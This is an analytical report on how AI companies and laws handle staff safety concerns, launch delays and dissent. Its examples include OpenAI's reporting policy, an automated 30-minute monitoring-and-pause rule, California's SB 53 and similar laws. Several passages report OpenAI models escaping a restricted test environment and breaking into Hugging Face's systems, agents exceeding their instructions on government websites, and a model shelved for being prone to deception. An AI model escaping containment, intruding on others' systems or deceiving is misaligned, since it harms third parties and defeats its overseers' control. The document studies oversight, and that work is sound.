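The boundary between misconduct and a safety concern is not entirely clear. An intentional violation of an AI safety policy is misconduct, but OpenAI lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern. A team might therefore face an investigation for knowingly skipping a required test but not for forgetting it, even though the omission could be equally dangerous in both cases.

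A company has reason to handle safety concerns differently from misconduct. Misconduct cases usually turn on what someone did, which an investigator can settle. A safety concern often involves uncertain evidence and honest disagreement, and the company's compliance team is not well placed to judge whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI instead asks that team to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. This is sensible, and it would have helped with Challenger, where the right people did not have the information. But it doesn't explain why these concerns should have no deadline, since a company can set a date for an answer without requiring certainty.

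The list of recipients is a strength because it extends to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. However, the compliance team and its experts decide whether to send a concern there, and they may conclude that the right people have already dealt with it. For the evaluation lead, this route could replace four handovers with one, but that handover might still fail or take more than nine days.

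OpenAI employees can report concerns anonymously through the Integrity Line, which the company introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). The compliance team can use it to ask an anonymous reporter further questions, which helps when a short message can't fully explain a technical concern. In a small evaluation team, though, the details of the concern may identify the reporter.

OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone who has raised a concern, and allows staff to go to outside authorities without telling the company first. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. Companies need an exception like this, but a manager could use a bad performance review to punish someone. AIWI warns more generally that internal policies do not create enforceable rights unless they do so explicitly, and that US technology companies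 typically keep broad freedom to dismiss people. To enforce a promise of protection in court, an employee will usually need a law to rely on.

### The 30-minute rule

In August 2026 OpenAI adopted a much stricter rule for its models' behaviour during training and testing. An automated system looks for activity such as unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

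This rule has all six parts of escalation capacity. The paging system is the channel, the flag is the trigger, and the recipients can stop the work. They have a deadline and must reach a conclusion, and the default is to pause. Staff who want the activity to continue have to show that the alert is false, whereas the engineers at Thiokol had to show that the launch was dangerous.

The evaluation lead's 10% estimate illustrates the difference. If an alert has a 10% chance of being real and nobody can rule it out in half an hour, the activity should stop. But neither company's reporting policy requires a launch to stop when someone has a concern about it that is just as likely to be right.

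The rule covers all use of Astra with tools. For models at least as capable as one called Sol, it covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. It depends on the monitoring system to detect the problem and on staff to carry out the pause. Monitoring also takes substantial computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of what the monitored work uses to run its models.

A company could use the same structure for human concerns about a launch, but it would need a deadline longer than 30 minutes and a narrower trigger. Postponing a product is much more disruptive than pausing one experiment for an afternoon, and if any concern could delay a launch, people would have a strong incentive to raise weak objections to projects they disliked. Under a narrower rule, an evaluation lead could file a written concern about a severe fault, and the launch would wait unless a named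 executive answered it within two working days. The executive could answer the concern and still go ahead with the launch.

### What the law requires

Laws can supply some of the parts of an escalation process that companies leave out, and they can protect an employee when the company breaks its own promises. The most relevant laws differ greatly in whom they protect and what they require.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | New York's RAISE Act |
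|---|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others | No specific group |
| Reportable matters | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act | Breaches of EU law in certain areas, including AI | Critical safety incidents |
| Recipients | Attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company | Internal channel or public authority | Office in the state's financial regulator |
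| Answer to the reporter | Monthly updates from large developers | Acknowledgement in 7 days, feedback within 3 months | None required |

#### California

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It has extra requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The text that the California Legislature passed bars these companies from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and from using a contract to prevent the report. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few ways, such as helping to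 create a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They must update the reporter monthly on the investigation and share reports and responses with directors and officers at least quarterly, excluding any director or officer whom the report accuses. The board therefore eventually hears about concerns even if managers do not pass them on. In the hypothetical launch, however, the first monthly update and the quarterly briefing could both come after the release, and SB 53 does not require the company to hold a release while it investigates.

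SB 53 gives employees fairly strong protection in court. Retaliation is often hard to prove because an employer can usually find another reason to dismiss someone. Under SB 53, an employee who sues has to show that their report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons, even without the report. A court can also order temporary relief before the case ends, and must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from reporting concerns.

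The main weakness of this protection is in whom and what it covers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility. The law covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI thinks this might include anyone who works on information security, or only the part of a safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. The law excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models. The evaluation lead would probably qualify, but an engineer on the product team who noticed the same fault might not.

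The danger also has to be very large. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths appears to fall below the threshold, and that an employee may find it extremely hard to estimate the harm from a new kind of fault. A covered employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under this part of the law if the company identified and punished them.

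Employees outside the covered group have some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of legal violations. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so if a company skips a test it committed to in its framework, any employee can report that as a breach of the law. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, according to the Institute for Law & AI, compared with up to $1 million for some other violations of SB 53. For a company with revenue in the hundreds of millions, the threat of an employee lawsuit is probably a much stronger deterrent.

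#### The European Union

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which is not specific to AI, requires organisations with at least 50 workers to have internal reporting channels that meet the deadlines in the table. People may also go straight to a public authority. Since August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. The European AI Office, which oversees the most capable models, also has its own anonymous reporting tool.

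The directive protects far more kinds of people than SB 53 does. OpenAI's appendix for EU countries extends protection to former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders, board members and people who help someone report. A person who goes to the press is protected only in limited circumstances, such as when an earlier report led to no appropriate action in time or when the public faces an imminent or manifest danger. If an employee suffers harm after reporting, the employer must prove that it had a reason other than the report.

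The directive's weak point is again the kind of report it covers. It applies to breaches of law, so a report about a worrying but lawful release may fall outside it. The AI Act narrows this gap somewhat because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and failing to do so would be a breach.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the act, contains more about internal culture. Its indicators of a healthy risk culture include staff who feel comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people use, yearly reminders about whistleblower protection, and no retaliation against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks. Companies have some freedom in how they meet these indicators, but they must report serious incidents to authorities within two to 15 days,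 depending on the type of harm, if they have signed the code. This reporting goes from the company to the regulator and begins only after something has gone wrong.

#### New York

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it closer to California's law and gave New York's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) dates the amendments to 27 March.

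New York's amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lacks an important part of California's approach. It has no clause barring large developers from retaliating against employees who disclose AI risks, and it does not require an internal reporting channel. An earlier version of the bill had such a clause, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation for each employee, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*.

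New York's law requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California allows 15 days for incidents without such a risk. In New York, any member of the public can also report an incident, which presumably includes employees, but the state office that receives the reports is only required to review those from developers and can choose whether to review the rest.

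The omission matters less than it would in California because New York's general whistleblower law is broader. The Institute for Law & AI notes that it covers contractors and dangers to public health and safety, even if only one person is at risk. An evaluation lead in New York might therefore be better protected by that law than a colleague in California would be by SB 53, but would have no right to a monthly answer.

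#### Federal proposals

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations to Congress, the Justice Department or their own superiors. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay. As of June, Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026) listed no progress since the bill was sent to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced. Supporters outside Congress include 22 groups that wrote to the committee's chairman, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

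Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), from October, describes a newer House bill that would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at current or former workplaces under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency. The bill would probably apply to most commercial AI companies, since the agency has authority over most businesses. But because it protects disclosures of wrongdoing, it may not cover concerns about a model that is dangerous but breaks no rule.

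Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that ordinary whistleblower laws failed the AI employees who campaigned in 2024 for a right to warn the public because the risks those employees feared were not yet illegal. The argument for covering lawful dangers is persuasive, although a broad definition would also protect some people who had merely lost a reasonable technical debate. Requiring reasonable belief, as SB 53 does, would exclude the weakest claims. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

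## Delay: the power to stop or wait

Suppose the evaluation lead's memo reaches the executive within two days, with the 10% estimate unchanged. The launch is now a week away, but the test takes three weeks. If the company has never decided how to postpone a launch, it will have to improvise while its sales staff are already briefing customers.

### Forms of delay

A hold stops training, testing or release until the company has met a stated condition. The wording of the condition determines whether outsiders can check that the company has met it. For example, anyone can check whether a three-week test has ended without finding a fault. When OpenAI stopped training its latest models in September 2026, it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government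 sites*. Nobody outside OpenAI can check that condition, because it depends on the company's own confidence.

A minimum review period guarantees reviewers time whether or not anyone has a concern. A company that wants to try a new drug on people in the United States has to file its plans with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and then wait 30 days. The trial may then begin unless the FDA has ordered a hold. The main advantage is that reviewers get this time without having to accuse anyone of wrongdoing. The drawback is that harmless products have to wait as long as dangerous ones.

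In a staged release, a company gives a product to a few users first and adds more if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in four sizes between February and November 2019. It moved much faster with Astra in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations got the model first and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days". A first stage that short is likely to reveal common faults but miss rare ones. If a fault appears on average once in 100,000 conversations, there is only about an 18% chance that it will appear in 20,000 conversations. Staging also gives little protection when one malicious user is enough to cause harm and that user is in the first group.

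Stop-work authority lets any worker halt the work immediately. The best-known example is Toyota's assembly line, where a worker who notices a defect pulls a cord to call a team leader. If they cannot solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work area, the line stops. Stopping is the default, as it is under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspicious model behaviour. This is practical for Toyota because most problems take seconds or minutes to fix, and because a defect costs more to repair once the car is finished.

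Stop-work authority suits a training run better than a launch, since engineers can usually pause a run and restart it from a saved copy. But the authority has no effect unless someone uses it. Every worker on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had the authority to stop the job, and the well still blew out in April 2010, killing 11 people.

### Who has to produce the evidence

Every company that reviews its products has a rule, written or unwritten, about the burden of proof. Under "proceed unless shown unsafe", a launch goes ahead unless someone produces convincing evidence of danger, while under "wait until shown safe", it waits until someone produces convincing evidence of safety. The two rules lead to opposite decisions only when the evidence is unclear, which is common shortly before the launch of a new model. The engineers who worried about Challenger and Columbia were in effect held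 to the first rule and had to prove a danger without the data to do so.

US drug law has used both rules. Under a 1938 act, a new drug could go on sale 60 days after the manufacturer applied, unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. She was still asking for better data when doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the rule so that no new drug could go on sale until the FDA had approved it.

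When Kelsey first sent the application back, neither she nor anyone else at the FDA suspected birth defects. Her demand for evidence of safety allowed time for that danger to emerge. A rule that requires proof of danger cannot do this, because someone has to think of the danger before they can prove it. But Kelsey had to use a loophole, and a less stubborn reviewer might have let the 60 days run out.

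No test can rule out every fault in a large model, so "shown safe" cannot mean certain to be safe. A company that demands certainty will either release nothing or, more likely, start ignoring its own rule. Companies therefore have to say beforehand how much evidence is enough, and that amount should depend on what would be lost by waiting and what the delay might prevent.

### The price of three weeks

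Suppose that delaying the hypothetical launch by three weeks would cost $15 million. There is a 10% chance that the fault exists, in which case it would cause $300 million of harm, and the test has an 80% chance of revealing it. If the company fixes any fault it finds, waiting prevents expected harm of 0.1 × 0.8 × $300 million = $24 million. That is $9 million more than the delay would cost, even though the test will most likely find nothing.

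This conclusion is fragile, as the table shows.

| Situation | Expected harm avoided by waiting | Result of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | $24 million | $9 million gain |
| The fault has a 5% probability | $12 million | $3 million loss |
| The company bears half the harm | $12 million for the company | $3 million loss for the company |
| The company could launch, test at the same time and withdraw the model | $2.4 million | $12.6 million loss |

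The break-even probability is 6.25%. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unfamiliar fault precisely enough to tell 10% from 5%, so a product manager can reasonably say 5%. The decision then depends on who has the burden of proof. The company launches if the lead has to show that the probability is above 6.25%, and waits if the product team has to show that it is below.

The company may also bear only part of the harm. If half of it falls on users and bystanders who are never compensated, waiting is still worth $24 million to everyone together but only $12 million to the company. An honest executive acting for shareholders would then launch, and would be right about the company's interests. More safety staff would not change this, because the executive already has the correct numbers. Liability law can help by making the company pay for more of the harm, and so can moving the decision outside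 the company. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for dropping a model in September 2026, but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

The last row covers launching on schedule while testing continues, which product teams often propose. Suppose the harm builds up evenly over 30 weeks and the company can withdraw the model as soon as the test finds the fault. Waiting then prevents only the harm of the first three weeks, a tenth of the total. With the original numbers, waiting is better only if more than 62.5% of the harm would come in those three weeks. Launching while testing is therefore clearly better for slow and reversible harm. It is a bad idea if most of the harm happens at once or if the company can't undo it, for example because it has published the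 model's weights.

This estimate leaves out two smaller costs. If repairing a fault found by the test takes another three weeks, that adds 0.08 × $15 million = $1.2 million to the expected cost. If the test also wrongly flags 10% of sound models, and each false alarm takes three weeks to resolve, that adds another $1.35 million. The total is then about $17.6 million, which is still less than $24 million.

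The company can use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop waiting. If the test finds nothing, the probability of a fault falls from 10% to 0.02 ÷ 0.92, or about 2.2% (ignoring false alarms). A second three-week test with different blind spots would cost another $15 million and prevent at most $5.2 million of expected harm. The company should therefore launch, and a reviewer who still objects needs a new reason.

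### Reviews squeezed into days

Companies trying to save time tend to shorten a review rather than abolish it. Frimpong calls this "temporal compression" and argues that faster development cycles turn oversight into a procedure with little substance. He proposes the idea as part of a framework and does not measure how often it happens.

The launch of OpenAI's GPT-4o is the best-documented case at a frontier company. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that leaders had set a May launch date and that safety staff felt pressure to rush a new testing process meant to prevent catastrophic harm. One person told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. A member of OpenAI's Preparedness team confirmed that the tests took a single week, and said that this was enough time to complete them but that the schedule had been squeezed and the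 team was rethinking its approach. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

That September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that staff had too little time to double-check their work, and that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's safety report rated GPT-4o slightly above the threshold for "medium" persuasion risk, and the Preparedness Framework of the time permitted release at that level. A longer review might therefore have led to the same release with better-informed safeguards. The case is good evidence that a launch date determined the length of a review, but much weaker evidence that the short review did harm.

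In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that staff and outside groups now had days for evaluations that had once taken months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

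OpenAI's reply is plausible for tests that a computer can run thousands of times. It is less convincing for the kind of search that took two months with GPT-4, where people don't know beforehand what they are looking for. Suppose the evaluation lead gets one week instead of three, and a week gives only a 20% chance of revealing the fault if it exists. A clean result then lowers the probability of the fault from 10% to about 8%, which is still above the break-even point. But whoever writes the executive's summary can truthfully report that testing found no evidence of a fault, and the executive may not ask how much testing there was.

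Meta reduced the time for human review much further. In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of the privacy and social risks of product changes. Previously, reviewers had to approve a change before engineers could send it to users. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements. The team itself confirms that it has met them. People review a project if it poses new risks or the team asks, but not by default.

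Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that human experts would still handle novel and complex issues. But NPR reported that the documents showed Meta was considering automation in areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. A former executive told NPR that launching more things faster, with less scrutiny, would increase the risks.

Meta has a reasonable argument for sorting changes by risk. Most product changes are trivial, and a second human check on every one would block good changes for little benefit. But the sorting relies on a questionnaire that the product team fills in. A team that has not noticed a danger will not mention it, and the change may go through as low-risk. Human reviewers could ask questions that are not on the form. Meta could find out how much this matters by sending a random sample of automatically approved changes to human reviewers and counting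 how often they disagree with the approval.

### Time pressure and ethical conduct

Shorter reviews leave less time for tests, and hurry may also make people behave worse. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), Darley and Batson asked 40 theology students to walk to another building and give a short talk. They told some students that they were late and others that they had time to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. One of the ten students in the greatest hurry offered help, compared with five of the eight in the least hurry. Students assigned to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan were not significantly more likely to help than those given another topic.

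The groups were tiny, and later studies of time pressure have had mixed results. In *Honesty Requires Time (and Lack of Justifications)*, Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012) had people roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. People who had to answer within seconds reported suspiciously high numbers more often. But Van der Cruyssen and colleagues (2020) repeated one of the two experiments twice with larger samples and found no clear effect of time pressure. Köbis and colleagues (2019) conducted a meta-analysis of time pressure and other ways of making people rely on intuition. They found more lying when the victim was abstract, but not when a specific person would suffer. Future users of a model are fairly abstract to the people testing it, so the result for abstract victims may be the relevant one.

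None of these experiments closely resembles a model launch. The participants acted alone, within seconds or minutes, and had little at stake, whereas a safety team has colleagues, written procedures and at least several days. The experiments make it plausible that hurried reviewers overlook things they would otherwise care about, but the loss of testing time is a simpler and probably more important explanation for weak reviews.

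### OpenAI's pause in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face and several other services. OpenAI had noticed warning signs weeks earlier (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026), so it had an earlier opportunity to stop.

After the break-in, OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It later let this work resume case by case, under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had played no part in the break-in. During those two weeks, OpenAI isolated its research environments more strictly and extended its monitoring.

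On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, its Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and the company told the White House that the release would be late. This was a case of "wait until shown safe", because nobody had yet established that Astra was over the threshold. OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to all Astra work, and a large part of that work stopped until engineers could move it to safer environments.

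OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. On 18 August it said it wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs before going ahead. It restarted the run on 28 August, and explained four days later that new safety and security requirements were in place. This explanation covered the security of the model's environment as well as the model's behaviour, which had been the only concern in the first. OpenAI published encouraging results on Astra's behaviour at the same time, but did not say which result had met the original condition.

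By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model two days later. That was 27 days after the finding that had slowed the release.

#### What it cost

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figure. Experts put the computing cost of investigating the break-in at between $4 million and $15 million, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). That estimate does not cover the pause itself, and work on products for customers continued throughout. The new monitoring also requires additional computing power on an ongoing basis. In August, executives had no estimate of how much delay the new safety process would cause, 杨 reported in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, an article on a Chinese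 financial news site.

The commercial timing was poor. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, and its annualised revenue of roughly $40 billion was well behind Anthropic's $65 billion, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). At that rate, OpenAI takes in the $15 million in the hypothetical launch in a little over three hours. OpenAI kept earning money from its older models during the pause, so it probably lost mainly growth and research time, which are much harder to measure.

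#### Who decided

OpenAI's two statements use "we" throughout and do not identify who decided to pause. Altman explained the decision publicly, writing that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). He also told reporters that no single event had been decisive. Leadership therefore at least endorsed the pause. It is not publicly known whether the Safety Advisory Group proposed it or whether the Safety and Security Committee would have insisted on it.

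Departures may also have contributed to the pause. Several senior safety and ethics staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, the ability to quit gave staff some real authority over the decision, as it did in 2023.

#### Pausing before and after an incident

A pause after an incident is weaker evidence of effective oversight than a pause before one. Once models have broken into another company's systems, the danger is evident, journalists and officials are asking questions, and continuing might hurt the company more than stopping. Before an incident, the danger may be only a 10% estimate in a memo. Delay is certain to set the company back and the harm is only possible, so someone has to be able to impose the delay on people who would prefer to continue.

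The two-week halt is therefore weak evidence. The slowdown after 7 August is better evidence, because OpenAI had written down the threshold years earlier and acted on test results before Astra had caused any known harm. But the slowdown came only weeks after the break-in, when the company was already under scrutiny. According to Forlini, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but also that the incident had underscored their urgency. Both statements could be true, so it is hard to know what the company would have done without the break-in and the scrutiny.

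OpenAI paused training again in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training had resumed by 23 October, after the company tightened security and barred internet access. The pause lasted about four weeks. A separate decision to suspend internal use of a model designed for long tasks also followed an incident.

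The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest case. OpenAI confirmed it on 28 September (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned an October release, but the model did badly on alignment tests. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its task, Jackson reported. OpenAI acted on a test result before the public had access to the model, and cancelled the release instead of postponing it by a few weeks. But the decision came in the same week as the second pause, so even this case doesn't come from a calm period.

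### Whether delay helps less careful rivals

The most serious objection to waiting is that it also harms people. Those who would have benefited from the model go without it, and a careless company may overtake a careful one that waits. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes the argument that one developer pausing while others continue without strong safeguards could make the world less safe (Axios quoted it when OpenAI slowed Astra). President Trump made a national version of this argument after OpenAI's second pause, saying that critics wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", Condon reported.

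Evidence from drug regulation supports the part about lost benefits. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs reaching the US market each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law, and concluded that patients lost more than they gained. Critics point out that drug innovation also slowed in countries without the law, so the law probably caused only part of the fall. Still, some patients missed useful drugs, and they were much less visible than the victims of thalidomide.

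These losses belong in the calculation for the hypothetical launch. If three weeks without the model would also cost the public $10 million in benefits, the total cost of waiting rises to $25 million, slightly more than the $24 million of harm it prevents, and the company should launch. The objection can therefore change the decision, but anyone who counts the public's lost benefits also has to count all of the harm to the public. A company that makes this argument while ignoring half the damage is counting selectively in its own favor.

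The argument about rivals depends heavily on the length of the delay. Suppose a company is four months ahead of its nearest competitor. A three-week test uses up about a sixth of that lead if the competitor keeps going and the company makes no other progress. In practice the company would lose less, because holding one release does not stop research on the next model. Six such delays in a row might use up the whole lead. The argument is therefore weak against a single test with a fixed end but strong against an open-ended halt by one company. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, draws a similar distinction. Axios reported her argument that pacing development is about labs having "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not about a fixed delay.

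It also matters whether the rival really is less careful. Most companies probably believe their competitors are less careful, and they cannot all be right. In August 2026 Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, while OpenAI paused some of its work. If each company had assumed the other was less careful, neither would have paused.

A staged release can recover some of the benefits of an early launch. When OpenAI released Astra, it planned to let a small group of testers use the advanced cybersecurity functions first and then widen access for defenders. Defenders could start finding flaws in their own systems while most potential attackers still had a restricted version. A staged release works this way only if the company can tell defenders from attackers.

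For longer delays, companies would have to stop together. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September Altman raised the possibility of a coordinated pause with rival labs, although agreement might be hard to reach. A month earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for tools to coordinate the pace of development across labs and countries. Such tools would have to let each company check that the others had stopped, which is difficult when most of the work happens on private computers and no outsider can see a training run.

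## Dissent: why staff speak up or stay silent

Nobody will postpone the hypothetical launch unless the evaluation lead objects, and the lead has good reasons to keep quiet. The fault probably does not exist, an objection would irritate colleagues, and the head of product may hold it against the lead at the next promotion round.

Dissent is open disagreement by a member of the organisation with a decision or practice. It is one of several things the lead could do:

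| Form | What the evaluation lead might do |
|---|---|
| Question | Ask a manager whether anyone has tested for the fault |
| Dissent | Tell the product team that the launch should wait |
| Formal report | File the concern under the company's reporting policy |
| Resignation | Leave, with or without giving a reason |
| Public warning | Tell a journalist about the fault or post about it online |

Asking a question is the safest of these options but also the easiest to dismiss. Dissent puts the disagreement on record, and a formal report also starts a procedure. People often combine these options, for example by resigning and publicly explaining why.

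In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman divided responses to a declining organisation into exit (leaving it) and voice (trying to change it). He argued that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality often leave first and would also have complained most effectively. Suppose four members of a ten-person safety team are willing to object to a risky launch. If three resign over it and the company replaces them with less worried people, only one person will be left to object to the next launch.

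But voice also gets much of its force from the possibility of exit. OpenAI's board gave way in 2023 because staff could plausibly leave. Hirschman thought loyalty was useful partly because it keeps people in an organisation long enough to speak up, while they can still threaten to leave.

### Why people say nothing

Sometimes people don't object because they don't see an ethical issue. Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick called this "ethical fading" in a 2004 paper of that name. They argued that people deceive themselves, often without noticing, by treating a moral decision as a business or technical one. Euphemisms and a series of small, similar steps make this self-deception easier. The instruction given at Thiokol before the Challenger launch, to put on a "management hat", fits this description well.

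The 2004 paper is theoretical, but Tenbrunsel and Messick had published related experiments in 1999. Participants played manufacturers who had agreed to limit pollution. Those who faced a small fine for breaking the agreement kept to it less often than those who faced no fine, and were more likely to see the choice as a business decision. A safety review with mild penalties could conceivably have the same effect, if product teams start to treat missing a test as a business decision.

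One of the interviews by Ali and colleagues may show ethical fading at a technology company. A director said he had never noticed an ethical problem close to a launch and that such issues "rarely surface" because the company was well managed. Yet academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. He may have been defending his employer, and a reader cannot tell from an interview whether he sincerely failed to see the problems.

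Others see the issue but avoid moral language. Frederick Bird and James Waters described this in *The Moral Muteness of Managers* (1989), based on interviews with 60 managers. Many cared about ethics and acted on it, but told colleagues that they were serving the organisation's interests. Bird and Waters thought that managers avoided moral talk because it can sound like an accusation, start an argument that nobody can settle, or make the speaker seem naive.

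An ethics worker whom Ali and colleagues call Kate deliberately avoided words like "fairness" or "ethics" almost entirely with product teams and offered to help them make a better product instead. This is probably a good tactic for someone without formal authority, but it limits what she can object to. If the evaluation lead describes the fault as a threat to user satisfaction, the product team can reply that most users will never notice it, which may be true even if the fault would badly hurt people who do not use the product.

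Finally, people may recognise a problem and be willing to call it wrong, but expect that speaking up will be futile or dangerous. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), another theoretical paper, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that this belief can spread through an organisation. They argued that it starts with managers who dislike criticism and assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is healthy. These managers centralise decisions and ask for little feedback, so staff conclude that speaking up is futile or dangerous and pass that belief on to newcomers.

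Some of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed feared the consequences of speaking up. One said that "being very loud about putting more brakes on it" was risky because the process did not provide for it. Another, Dave, had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to have to stop a launch or blow the whistle himself, and he realised that nothing protected him.

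These kinds of silence need different remedies. An anonymous hotline could have helped Dave, but it would not help someone who has not noticed a problem or who believes nobody will act on the report. Someone from outside the team may counter ethical fading by asking who could be harmed. Including the same question on a review form makes it easier for people like Kate to answer in moral terms. Frimpong draws on ethical fading and organisational silence to argue that ethical concerns can lose influence without anyone deliberately suppressing them.

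### What the studies found

For a 2003 study, Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from several industries. About 85% had at least once not raised an issue they considered important with a superior. The most common reason, given by about 30%, was fear of being labelled negatively, for example as a troublemaker. A quarter thought that speaking up would be useless, and slightly fewer feared punishment. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a ban on retaliation addresses only some of the reasons for silence, since no policy can stop colleagues from privately thinking that someone complains too much.

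Silence also distorts the figures that managers rely on. Amy Edmondson (1996) studied drug errors in eight hospital units over six months. Units whose staff rated their nurse managers and working relationships more highly had more recorded errors, although she had expected better-led teams to make fewer. Rates across the units ranged from about two to 24 per 1,000 patient-days.

Edmondson suspected that staff in the well-led units were more willing to report errors. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates or the survey results, visited the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the recorded error rates. Eight units is a very small sample, and nobody knew how many errors the staff had made. Still, the study gives a strong reason not to judge a safety team by how few problems it reports.

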